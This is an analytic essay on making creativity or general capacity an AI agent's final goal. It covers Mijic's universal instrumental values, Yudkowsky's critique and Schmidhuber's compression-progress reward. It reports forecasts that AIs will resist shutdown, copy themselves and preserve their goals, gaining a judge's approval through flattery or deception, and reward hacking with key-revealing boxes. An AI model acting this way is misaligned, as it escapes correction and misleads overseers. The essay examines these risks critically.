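# Creativity and General Capacity to Achieve Goals as Optimisation Targets for an Artificial Agent

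## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

An artificial agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its designers normally give it a specific goal, such as winning at chess or sorting parcels. Some writers have instead proposed an agent that aims only to become more creative, or more able to achieve a broad range of goals that might come up later. Creativity or this general capacity would then be the agent's optimisation target, the quantity that its choices should make as large as possible.

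It is not clear that "make yourself able to do anything" has a definite meaning as an instruction, as "maximise your score" does once somebody has written down the rules of the game. For example, an idle heir and a surgeon with heavy debts can each do many things that the other cannot, and the phrase alone gives no way to rank them.

The proposal attracts people mainly because human goals are hard to write down. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* argues that people do not know their own values and can discover them only through an error-prone search. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Capacity looks simple and neutral. Money, knowledge and working machinery help with almost any project, so an agent that gathers them seems to favour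 no particular project. This idea lay behind the 2008 proposals to turn universally useful means into ends.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Most of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, a model of an environment as states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on agents that learn from reward. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. The two states are high and low battery charge. In either state, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one. On low charge it can also go home and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

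"Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, so a state has to include whatever in the past still makes a difference. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, which for a robot usually includes its own motors and battery. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of taking each action. The designer writes down the goal as the reward function, so changing only that function gives the agent a new goal in the same world.

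An agent receives rewards over time, so the model must specify how to weigh early rewards against later ones. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a junction. The left road gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing on the way back, while the right road gives nothing immediately and 2 on the way back. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the left road is better. At γ = 0.9, always taking the right road is worth about 9.5, and always taking the left is worth about 5.3. At γ = 0.5, the two roads are worth the same.

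The optimal value of a state is the greatest expected total reward, discounted in this way, that any policy can obtain from it. It equals the expected reward of the best action there plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. Suppose the robot collects 2 cans per step by searching and 1 by waiting, a search lowers the battery one level (from high to low, or from low to flat) half the time, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is then to search on high charge and recharge on low. The optimal values therefore satisfy v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [½ v(high) + ½ v(low)] and v(low) = 0.9 × v(high), which gives v(high) ≈ 13.8 and v(low) ≈ 12.4.

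Now keep the robot and the office and change only the goal.

| Goal | Optimal value, high charge | Optimal value, low charge |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cans (rewards as above) | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Stand still (1 for each step spent waiting) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Visit the base (1 for each recharge) | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Whether a full battery increases capacity depends on the robot's goal. It helps if the goal is to collect cans, makes no difference if the goal is to stand still, and gets in the way if the goal is to visit the base, because the robot has no recharge action when its charge is high. Sutton and Barto left that action out because they reasoned that recharging a full battery would always be foolish, which is true if the goal is to collect cans.

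Philosophers and decision theorists often use a different set-up, in which the goal concerns the final outcome and not each step along the way. A utility function assigns a number to every final outcome. A lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. In an example from the essay on terminal values, someone's sister has pneumonia, and she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0, so these probabilities are also the expected utilities of the two actions, and the decision is to give her the drug.

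In this story, the sister's life is the brother's final goal (many writers say "terminal value"), something an agent wants for its own sake. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps to reach another goal. Instrumental goals depend on beliefs about what leads to what. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, with his final goal unchanged. Instrumental value is also a rule of thumb that fails in particular cases. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of getting into a car, which is usually a good step towards reaching the shop, but not if it means tearing off the door with a steam shovel.

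Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that they raise the chance of achieving a very wide range of final goals in a very wide range of situations. His first example is staying in existence, since an agent that still exists later can usually do more towards whatever it is trying to achieve. The proposal to aim at capacity turns convergent instrumental goals into final goals, so the agent no longer has a further goal against which to check them.

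### Bits, coins and a faulty switch

Some measures of capacity do not refer to goals. They quantify how much an agent can affect, using a unit from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon faced a partly similar problem. An engineer who builds a telegraph line does not know which message will be sent, so the line has to work for every possible message, and its quality cannot depend on what any of them means.

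Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, it is the sum of −pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of the second variable minus the entropy that remains once the first is known. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines whether a switch is set up or down, and a lamp in the next room shows the setting. A loose wire makes the lamp show the wrong setting at random 1% of the time. Before looking at the lamp, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.99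 × log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 × log₂ 0.01), or about 0.081 bits. The mutual information between the switch and the lamp is therefore about 0.919 bits.

The mutual information is less than 0.99 bits per setting, even though 99 settings in 100 come through correctly, because the receiver does not know where the errors are. Shannon gives this reason in his own example, a line carrying 0s and 1s with the same error rate. If the wire were so bad that the lamp flickered independently of the switch, half the settings would still match by luck. Counting the matches would give half a bit per setting, but the mutual information would be 0, because an observer could do as well by tossing a coin.

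The result also depends on how people use the switch. If they set it to "up" nine times in ten, the lamp conveys only about 0.41 bits, and if they never touch it, the lamp conveys nothing, however good the wire is. To measure the wire alone, Shannon takes the maximum over all possible ways of using the input and calls this the channel's capacity. The faulty switch reaches its maximum when people set it to "up" and "down" equally often, so the capacity is 0.919 bits. Empowerment, one of the main measures of an agent's capacity, is the same maximum with the agent's actions in place of the switch and its later observations in place of the lamp.

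### Whose capacity

The capacity to achieve goals can belong to an agent, a situation, or a person the agent serves, and an instruction to increase it has a different meaning in each case.

When capacity is treated as a property of the agent, it means skill. A chess grandmaster wins from positions that a beginner would lose, and an agent with general skill does well in many environments, not just chess. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. An agent told to increase its skill would study and practise.

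As a property of a situation, capacity is how much a skilled agent could achieve from it. An extra rook improves a grandmaster's position without making the grandmaster a better player. Optimal value is also a property of the situation, because its calculation assumes the best policy regardless of the agent's actual competence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals and assign an amount of it, which they write POWER, to each state of a Markov decision process. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses trees of choices and chance events that end in final outcomes. In these trees, a situation amounts to the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent's strategies could bring about from that point. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results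 from doing nothing. An agent told to increase its capacity in this sense would seek money, access and spare parts more than lessons.

The line between skill and openness is not perfectly sharp. Tarsney treats a cognitive improvement that lets an agent learn more from its evidence as a way of gaining information, which widens the set of lotteries open to it. On this view, an agent's future skill is part of its present situation. Skill and openness still differ, since a brilliant prisoner has plenty of skill but very little openness. Most measures in the literature concern openness.

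Capacity can also belong to someone other than the agent. A robot that tidies a workshop may increase what its owner can build without increasing what it can do itself, while a robot that locks the tool cupboard and keeps the key increases its own capacity but not its owner's. The two capacities need not conflict. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza whose members all like the same toppings and are so deferential that any of them could have changed the order by asking. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. When people want different things and will not give way, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. An agent that maximises its own capacity may then behave very differently from one that maximises its owner's.

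### Three tests

A measure of capacity must meet several requirements to serve as an optimisation target, and it may meet one well but fail another.

The least demanding test of a measure is definiteness, which means that it gives one value once its inputs are fixed. Shannon's capacity passes because the wire's error rates determine it, but "creativity" doesn't pass without further definition. The test requires the inputs to be stated, because some of them are choices and not facts. For example, Sutton and Barto ask whether a driver's actions begin at the pedals and steering wheel, at the tyres on the road, at the twitch of a muscle, or at the decision where to go. Each answer gives a usable model with a different list of actions, so two people may both count the driver's possible actions correctly and get different totals.

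A harder test is whether the ranking stays the same whichever goals are considered. The optimal value of a single goal fails this test, as the can-collecting robot shows. Averaging over goals gives each state one number, but the average depends on a goal distribution, which is the weight given to each goal. If the only two goals are collecting cans and visiting the base, high charge ranks higher until the base has more than two thirds of the weight, and then low charge does. Ordinary usage does not solve this because, as Tarsney notes, "power" can mean the ability to bring about what one happens to want. Someone who hopes to predict an agent without knowing its final goals needs a notion of power that does not depend on them, and so does a designer who chose capacity to avoid choosing goals.

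The remaining test is whether an agent that maximises the measure chooses sensibly over time. An agent that knows the optimal values can take whichever action looks best one step ahead and still do as well as possible in the long run, because those values already account for every later reward. This is not guaranteed when a measure of capacity replaces them. The can-collecting robot, if told only to keep its charge high, will wait forever, because waiting is the only action that never lowers the charge. Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

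Even with a sound measure of capacity, the designer has to decide at what time to measure it. An apprenticeship limits what a person can do for five years but lets them do more afterwards. An agent that maximises its capacity at the next step will refuse the apprenticeship, and one that maximises its capacity in ten years' time will probably accept. If an agent maximises its total capacity over the whole period, its choice will depend on the discount rate.

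## The proposal to turn universally useful means into final goals

In 2008 Roko Mijic, a mathematics student who blogged about ethics and technology, proposed a way to choose final goals without relying on anyone's tastes. Agents with very different final goals seem to need many of the same means, so Mijic suggested that people adopt those shared means as final goals. He called these means, which included creativity, universal instrumental values. Richard Hollerith, an older participant in the same online discussions, had been working for longer on a similar but more austere idea, which he called goal system zero.

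### From red hair to creativity

Mijic wrote U for a utility function that represents some idea of what is good in itself, and I(U) for the instrumental values that follow from it. He chose odd examples of U to show how little I(U) changes. Suppose a civilisation wants as many red-haired people as possible to be alive. Advances in physics, engineering, economics and communication would help by making a larger population possible. The same advances would help a civilisation that wants people to say as many prayers to Zeus as possible. Mijic called these advances "Progress" and argued that progress is an instrumental goal for any notion of value that grows with the number of people alive.

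Mijic derived the rest of his list from progress. Progress requires knowledge. It also requires creativity, because one moment of genius can bring a great deal of progress. Nobody can predict where such a moment will occur, and people who all think alike will have fewer of them, so he added diversity and certain kinds of personal and political freedom. He thought that even a goal that does not refer to people, such as maximising the number of paperclips in the universe, would lead to the same list.

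The early steps are more convincing than the later ones. Better physics probably helps with making paperclips, but human freedom helps only while free people are the best source of new ideas. If machines are better at inventing, a civilisation devoted to paperclips has no reason to keep people free, or to keep them at all. Some goals also need very little progress. For example, creativity is of little use to the office robot whose only goal is to stand still.

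Mijic's aim was to give a precise philosophy to transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He did not intend his list as the goal of a powerful AI, and he wrote that it would be far too dangerous to build brand-new philosophical ideas, including his own, into a "seed AI", one that goes on to improve itself. For that purpose he favoured coherent extrapolated volition, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Mijic's critics nevertheless asked what an AI with the final goals on his list would do, and most of their objections apply to any agent that has those goals.

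### Goal system zero

Hollerith wanted an intelligent system to make the process that carries out its goals more secure and robust, and to refine that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology. He expected the first aim to involve sending machines away from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and building the capacity for vast computations. The scheme does not treat freedom or diversity as goals in themselves. It is also slightly circular, because the only goals the process carries out are its own security and knowledge.

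Tyler's *Handicapped Superintelligence* reports that Hollerith described departures from the most fundamental goal as "moral contaminants". Tyler defends a similar view on competitive grounds. In the film *Superman II*, a villain exploits Superman's concern for humans to attack him. Tyler fears that a civilisation would have the same weakness if it built machines that depended on humans or had to obey them. Humans are poorly suited to space travel, so machines that had to keep them around would tend to stay on a planet that a large meteorite might hit. If this civilisation met aliens without such attachments, it would probably lose. Tyler grants that such a meeting is unlikely soon, and that a single sufficiently powerful agent might keep an arbitrary goal for a long time.

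This is a good reason to be strong but a poor reason to value only strength. A civilisation that cares about humans also wants to defend itself against hostile aliens, because defeat would be bad for the humans. It is weaker only by the resources it uses on them in the meantime or the opportunities it passes up for their sake. Accepting that disadvantage is a mistake only if survival matters more than anything else, which Tyler's argument does not establish.

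Hollerith complained that Yudkowsky planned to put humanism at the centre of the future. Another participant replied that Hollerith was himself a human who had arrived at values not centred on humans, so starting from human values does not rule out arriving at such values. But someone who discards every human preference at the start has no grounds for rejecting even the maximisation of paperclips.

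One sympathiser expected a conscious AI to reach something like goal system zero without help. He thought it would see that its other goals were arbitrary and let go of them, as he believed people can do through meditation. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt this. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. An agent may understand exactly where its goal came from and still want it. The thesis is compatible with the existence of moral facts because, as Bostrom notes, an agent could be excellent at prediction and planning but lack whatever other faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

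### A forecast and a recommendation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro also made the observation that Mijic started from. In 2008 he argued that advanced AI systems would have a number of basic "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. They include improving oneself, protecting oneself, preserving one's utility function and acquiring resources. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes him as predicting that, unless its designers take special precautions, an AI will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro meant this as a warning. Mijic credited him with seeing the same regularity but read it as a guide to what a civilisation should value.

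Bostrom also uses convergence to predict behaviour. Observers who don't know an agent's final goals may still be able to infer some of its nearer objectives from what almost any goal would require. He gives filing a tax return as an example of a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since failing to file leads to trouble that interferes with most other aims. He uses the example to criticise the word "drive", because nobody would say that people have a drive to file their taxes. The example is also awkward for Mijic, because filing taxes is useful to people with all sorts of aims, but hardly anyone would propose it as a final goal.

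*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early design for a benevolent AI, had already made the logical point that convergence gives a subgoal no "magical powers" in any specific goal system. An agent that needs electricity to make paperclips has a reason to want electricity. If it learns that a million other agents need electricity for a million other purposes, it may expect more competition, but it has no additional reason to want electricity for its own sake. In 2008, one reader thought this remark had settled the matter and wondered why Yudkowsky was still writing long posts about it.

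One of the convergent instrumental goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, is a reason not to adopt the others as final goals. An agent's present final goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still has them, so the agent has a reason to prevent changes to them. Most agents would therefore resist replacing their final goals with Mijic's list. If the list contains whatever most agents pursue as a means, it should also contain the goal of resisting that replacement.

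An agent may sometimes have good reason to turn a means into a final goal. For example, it might miss out on good bargains because nobody trusts it to keep its side. Bostrom suggests that it could then make honouring its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, similarly argue that an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental drive to change its utility function so that it can cooperate and bargain better. In both cases, the agent makes the change because its old goals favour it, not because many other agents would find the same means useful.

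### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky published a reply to Mijic on 22 August 2008. He first objected to the word "universal". Whatever pressing a green button does, one can describe a possible mind whose utility function forbids pressing green buttons, so no action is useful to every possible mind. Yudkowsky did not put much weight on this objection, because Mijic could change "all minds" to "a supermajority of minds", and most minds would presumably press a button that gave them free energy.

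The weaker claim about "most" minds, however, has no meaning until someone decides how much weight each kind of mind gets, because nobody can take a census of possible minds. Someone must also decide how to divide events into kinds. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted agents who all need to get somewhere, and 40 go by car, 35 by boat and 25 by air. All 100 do the same thing if travel counts as one kind of action, but no majority does if driving, sailing and flying count as separate kinds. Yudkowsky granted Mijic a fixed weighting and fixed categories for the sake of argument, since the number of agents who do a given thing then has a definite value. Anyone who wants to measure capacity has to make similar choices about how to weight possible goals and which outcomes to count as different.

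Yudkowsky's best-known objection is that an agent that made travel a final goal because travel is useful would drive around with no destination. Every intelligent agent will find travel useful, since a car helps with fetching chocolate, getting to dinner parties, and even buying and manufacturing more cars. Yudkowsky also described the mistake as counting expected utility twice. Suppose a bar of chocolate has utility 10 for an agent. There is a bar in the cupboard, and a shop has one in stock with probability 0.9. Eating the bar at home is worth 10 and driving to the shop is worth 9, so the agent stays at home. If the agent also gives driving a value of 9 in its own right because driving is useful, the trip is worth 18, and the agent leaves the bar in the cupboard. It would still value the drive at 9 if it knew that the shop had sold out. People usually don't drive to the supermarket if they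 know the chocolate is gone, as Yudkowsky observed in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*.

A defender of capacity can partly answer this by distinguishing what an agent does from what it could do. An agent that wanted only to be able to travel would keep its car fuelled and in good repair, and might never drive it for any other purpose. This is less absurd than driving in circles, but if the agent has no other final goal, it will never have a reason to choose a destination.

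Another commenter defended driving on the grounds that a car amplifies both the good and the harm its driver does, so it is a good thing to give to someone who does more good than harm. This plausibly explains why capacity seems valuable to decent people thinking about themselves. But it makes the value of capacity depend on the goals it serves, whereas the proposal was attractive because it seemed to avoid choosing among goals.

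Yudkowsky also suspected that Mijic had not really derived his list. A procedure set in advance would have produced "drive a car" as readily as "creativity". Yudkowsky guessed that Mijic would feel uncomfortable about including the car and look for a reason to leave it out, but had felt no such discomfort about creativity because it appeals to humans. A commenter suggested a harsher addition to the list: destroying all agents with different goals. Someone else answered that organisms rarely wage war on the rest of their own species, because the losses are too great and they have more productive things to do. That is a fair point about rivals of similar strength, but the losses shrink as one agent becomes much stronger than the others, so destruction might return to the list for a very powerful AI. An exact definition of capacity would answer the charge that the list contains only goals its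 author likes, but only if the definition's author accepted whatever it ranked highest.

The last objection is that objectivity does not explain why popularity should matter. Once the weights and categories are fixed, the number of agents who pursue something as a means does not depend on who is counting. Mijic took this as a sign that his values were objective. Yudkowsky compared him to the Pebblesorters, imaginary creatures who think that a heap of pebbles is correct when the number of pebbles is prime. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, which is equally true in all times and places. The amount of health in a region also has a definite value once someone defines health precisely. Objectivity in this sense therefore gives no reason to prefer popular means to prime numbers or health. A paperclip maximiser could agree that most agents find travel useful without seeing that as a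 reason to change its goals.

On this account, the preference for widely shared goals is itself a value, and most possible agents lack it. Yudkowsky thought humans have it because evolution gave them a tendency to feel that a valid argument should persuade anyone. He did not object to relying on a human instinct, but he asked why someone who relied on this one should ignore the instincts that make people care about happiness, knowledge and health.

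The green button and the objection about popularity are serious problems for Mijic because he claimed that his values were more objective than other people's. They are much less serious for a designer who chooses capacity only because human goals are hard to write down, since that designer can admit that the choice reflects a human preference. The objections about weights, categories and the missing destination are equally strong against both.

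### Replies and a concession

Mijic first responded that Yudkowsky had set an impossible standard. On his reading, Yudkowsky argued that an ethical theory is objectively right only if every possible computing machine would agree with it, and that no theory qualifies because one possible machine answers "I disagree" to everything. Mijic rejected this definition and held that other criteria, rooted in reality, might single out certain systems of value, which he proposed to call "objectively canonical" instead of objectively right. This did not fully answer Yudkowsky, who did not think that a goal has to persuade all minds to be right. Yudkowsky had brought up the unpersuaded minds to show that Mijic's criterion was one among many, and the same is true of any criterion for being canonical.

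After long thought, Mijic conceded most of the argument. He wrote that finding universality compelling is itself a preference about values, and that people can in principle reject any such preference. He now considered the idea of objective morality nonsense. He thought an objectively canonical system of values could probably be rescued, but he no longer saw why anyone should care, although Hollerith apparently still did. He still thought the exercise had been useful, because it had made precise a "techno-worship" that he found throughout transhumanist writing, and so had exposed it to Yudkowsky's criticism.

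A reader called Carl had raised a different problem on Mijic's blog. Suppose agent X wants as much suffering as possible and agent Y wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants agents that share its values to become more capable, but neither wants capability to increase in general, and each would accept less capability in total if that helped its own side. Mijic replied that his wording had been ambiguous, and that he had meant that a very large set of agents, each considered in isolation, would arrive at the same idea of what to do.

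That clarification concedes a lot, because this kind of convergence makes agents similar without giving them a common goal. Two people who each want the last loaf in the shop can both describe their goal as "I want the loaf", but they are still in conflict. Carl's point does not depend on any claim about objectivity, so it also applies to an AI whose designer chose capacity for purely practical reasons. The AI would try to increase its own capacity, and that goal gives it no reason to want its designer to be capable as well.

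The most interesting defence of turning means into ends came from a participant in a later discussion. People want food, sex, health and status for their own sake, but from the standpoint of natural selection all of these began as means to reproduction. If human final goals have this origin, a final goal is not, in general, wrong because it used to be a means. The participant also thought that an agent might sensibly rewrite its utility function to aim at power if it became well integrated into a community and increasingly served the goals of others.

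The history is broadly right, and it shows that a final goal can be worth having even though it began as a means. But it is less encouraging for a designer. People who use contraception enjoy sex while preventing the reproduction it evolved to serve. If an engineer had given people a desire for sex so that they would reproduce, this would count as a design failure. A designer who makes capacity an AI's final goal, hoping that the AI will later put it to good use, takes the same risk.

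### Paperclips that need guarding

In 2026 a writer on computer systems and formal verification, the mathematical checking of designs, revived part of Mijic's reasoning without requiring anyone to adopt new final goals. The argument starts with a competent AI that wants to maximise paperclips. Paperclips can't respond to threats, and the AI doesn't know what natural disasters or rivals it will meet, so it has to invest in flexible intelligence to protect them. As it spreads through space, signals limited by the speed of light would take too long to travel to a central brain and back. High-frequency traders face the same problem on a small scale and pay to put their computers close to the exchanges. The AI would have to place capable minds wherever trouble might start. Since conditions differ from place to place, specialised minds would do better than identical copies. The result would be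 a universe with a great many distinct intelligences, whatever the original goal was.

This argument resembles Mijic's claim that even a paperclip maximiser needs creativity and diversity, but it gives a better reason for the diversity. The writer did not claim that the outcome would be good for humans, and thought that designers would still have to add some special deference to human-like minds. The diversity would also be limited, because the minds would have different skills and information but the AI would want them all to share its final goal. The writer answered that people share more than 99.5% of their DNA and still count as individuals, as do identical twins who would give the same answers to a survey about their values.

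Readers doubted that such a universe would be worth having. The minds in it might not be conscious or have anything like fun, and they might live in constant torment if that produced paperclips faster or more securely. One reader pointed out that the original AI would have to ensure that all its distant offspring kept its goal, which is the same alignment problem human designers face. The writer replied that evolution had goals most people do not share, yet it produced people, who matter. The writer also asked how anyone could define torment for minds not built like human brains. One critic came to find the argument somewhat comforting, but still preferred an empty universe to one full of anxious minds guarding paperclips.

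## Creativity as a quantity to maximise

Mijic included creativity in his list of values but did not propose a way to measure it. An agent meant to maximise creativity needs a numerical measure of it. Psychologists usually start from what they call the standard definition, which requires a creative idea or product to be both original and effective. Pearson (2020) notes in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* that until recently philosophers and psychologists fairly consistently required the same two properties, which they called novelty and value.

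### A judge inside the definition

Novelty alone is easy to produce. Anyone who tosses a coin 100 times gets one of about 10³⁰ possible sequences, almost certainly one that nobody has seen before. A program that fills pages with random letters can also keep producing original pages. The definition of creativity requires value as well as novelty to exclude such outputs.

In *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, Kim and Runco try to combine the definition's two halves, originality and effectiveness, into one score with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. Suppose a page of random letters scores 1 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, while a decent but conventional poem scores 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, the ordinary average ranks the random page above the poem, at 0.5 to 0.45. The geometric mean gives the random page 0 and the poem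 about 0.37.

Requiring effectiveness rules out noise, but somebody still has to score it, and a thing is effective only for some purpose. A new kind of fraud, for example, works very well for the fraudster. The philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and she is certain that there are more ways of being valuable than anybody could list. A designer who chose creativity because human goals are hard to write down would therefore have to write them down after all, or appoint a judge. An agent scored by a judge is optimising for the judge's approval, which it might get by flattery or deception as well as by good work.

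### Reward for saved bits

The best-developed attempt to do without a judge comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. His first systems earned reward in proportion to their prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error meant there was something to learn. But an agent rewarded this way would keep watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable and the errors stay large. From 1991 he instead rewarded improvement in the predictions.

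Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, states the idea in terms of data compression. A compressor is a program that stores data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities in it. Newton's law of gravity takes few symbols to write down, but it makes a great many observations of falling apples predictable, so a record of them needs much less space. The agent keeps its whole history of actions and observations, and a learning algorithm keeps looking for a better compressor. Whenever it finds one, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved:

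reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits needed to reproduce the history, including the bits that describe the compressor. A separate part of the agent learns which actions lead to such rewards.

Suppose an agent whose compressor can recognise only simple repetition receives three sequences of 1,000 bits each. The first is all zeros. The second comes from a fair coin. The third consists of ten-bit blocks, each with five random bits followed by the same five in reverse order, as in 0011001100. At first the third sequence takes as much space to store as the coin tosses. Once the agent notices the mirroring, it needs to store only half of each block, plus perhaps 30 bits to state the rule.

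| Sequence | Bits with old compressor | Bits with new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Mirrored blocks | 1,000 | 530 | 470 |

Another 1,000 bits of mirrored blocks would give the agent no reward, because it already knows the rule. Schmidhuber therefore distinguishes beauty from interestingness. Data is beautiful to an observer who can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits the observer needs is still falling.

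Both compressors have to be tested on the same history. If the agent compared the average compressed size of yesterday's observations with that of today's, it could earn reward by sitting in a dark room, where observations take little space to store and there is nothing to learn. Schmidhuber's rule gives no reward for sitting in the dark room or for watching static.

An agent can also learn where it is able to learn more. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. The agent only has to learn to open the next unopened red box. In less orderly environments, it must guess where progress will come from before it puts in any effort. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and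 Schmidhuber, 2026) studies when past progress is a guide to future progress. It proves that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and reports the same trend in experiments with three simple but universal kinds of computer program. How much progress to expect also depends on which data the agent assumes to be likely. The agent should expect much more progress under an assumption that favours data produced by short programs than under one based on length alone.

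Compression progress has a definite value once the compressor, learning algorithm and performance measure are fixed, and its definition doesn't refer to any goal. As Schmidhuber intends, it depends on the observer. For example, the digits of π look random to a learner that tracks only how often each digit follows another, although a very short program can compute them all. They therefore offer that learner no compression progress, but could offer a lot to one that searches for programs.

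Mathematicians are a harder case. Schmidhuber counts pure mathematicians among the creative people whom his principle explains, and a theorem that unifies many facts does shorten their description. But proving a conjecture that computers have already confirmed in billions of cases, and that everybody expected to be true, saves almost no bits, because the agent was already predicting those cases correctly. The proof may still be a great achievement. Schmidhuber also offers a cost measure that includes running time, in which halving the time is worth one bit. A theorem that made a calculation a million times faster would then be worth about 20 bits. He estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, an agent that learned to save 1% on one hour of input, for example by predicting the pattern of the wallpaper more accurately,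 would save 3.6 million bits.

### A box that reveals its own key

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), reporting live from the talk, complained that it left out most of art. People who admire Jackson Pollock's *Autumn Rhythm* may be responding to something like a fractal, but they enjoy the painting, not the short equation behind it.

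Schmidhuber proposed increased compression of environmental data as the utility function for an AI, expecting it to produce science and art. In the question period that followed, Yudkowsky objected that an AI would get the most out of this function by building something that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. He recounts the exchange in *AI Alignment*, the text of a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

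Suppose a box prints a million 1s, encrypted with a secret 256-bit key. The output looks like coin tosses to the agent and takes a million bits to store. Then the box displays the key. The agent can now replace the record with the key, a decryption program of perhaps 10,000 bits and the instruction "a million 1s", which saves about 990,000 bits. The next box, with a new key, saves even more, because the agent already has the decryption program. The key has to come from outside the agent, since a key it had picked itself would already be in its history.

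A box that reveals a key every minute provides a reward that never runs out, unlike a song heard too often. Predicting future progress from recent progress doesn't solve this, because the box will always have produced a recent breakthrough.

Maximising this reward is a poor way to pursue knowledge, let alone capacity, because it favours data that takes many bits to encode when it arrives but few afterwards. Over a lifetime, the total reward equals the number of bits needed to encode the data as it arrived minus the number needed to encode the whole history at the end. If the same box showed its key before printing, the agent would end up with the same knowledge and almost no reward. The mirrored blocks have the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent that notices the rule after 1,000 bits earns 470, but one that notices it only after 10,000 bits earns 4,970. An agent with some control over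 what it sees therefore has a reason to avoid the clue until it has collected enough puzzling data.

People enjoy something similar in a detective story, where the author withholds the solution until the last chapter, so the theory probably captures a real part of curiosity. But the formula gives full reward for each of a thousand stories with the same plot and different names, while readers tire of them.

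*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyses a closely related objection that Steve Rayhawk raised in 2009. A computer's random-number generator is a fixed program that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence. Suppose it turns a seed of n bits into 2ⁿ bits. An agent that first stores the sequence and then reads the seed can replace 2ⁿ bits with about n, and it can make this saving as large as it likes by increasing n.

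Looks notes that the trick fails for an agent with unlimited computing time that carries no penalty. Such an agent can store about n bits of the sequence, just enough to identify the seed, and then find the seed by trying every possibility, so being told the seed saves no bits. Looks also calculates that reading the seed saves only about log n bits if running time carries the logarithmic penalty described above. But Looks accepts that the objection applies to the agents for which Schmidhuber designed the principle, since they are too limited to try every seed.

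Looks's remedy is to weight the data in advance, so that progress on books and human faces counts and progress on pseudorandom sequences does not. This would exclude the box, but it would also bring back the judge, because somebody has to choose the weights.

Yudkowsky reports no reply from Schmidhuber, but Schmidhuber had probably heard this kind of objection by 2010, since Looks thanks both him and Rayhawk for discussion. The 2008 paper contains part of an answer. Schmidhuber writes there that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside, and that curiosity helps when rewards for doing so are rare. He explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might do harm. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity as a means, but it is less help to anyone who wants curiosity as the final goal. Even as a supplement, curiosity needs care. One of Schmidhuber's suggestions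 is simply to add the curiosity reward to the external reward, and a box worth a million bits a minute could then easily outweigh the task.

### Improbable by the old methods

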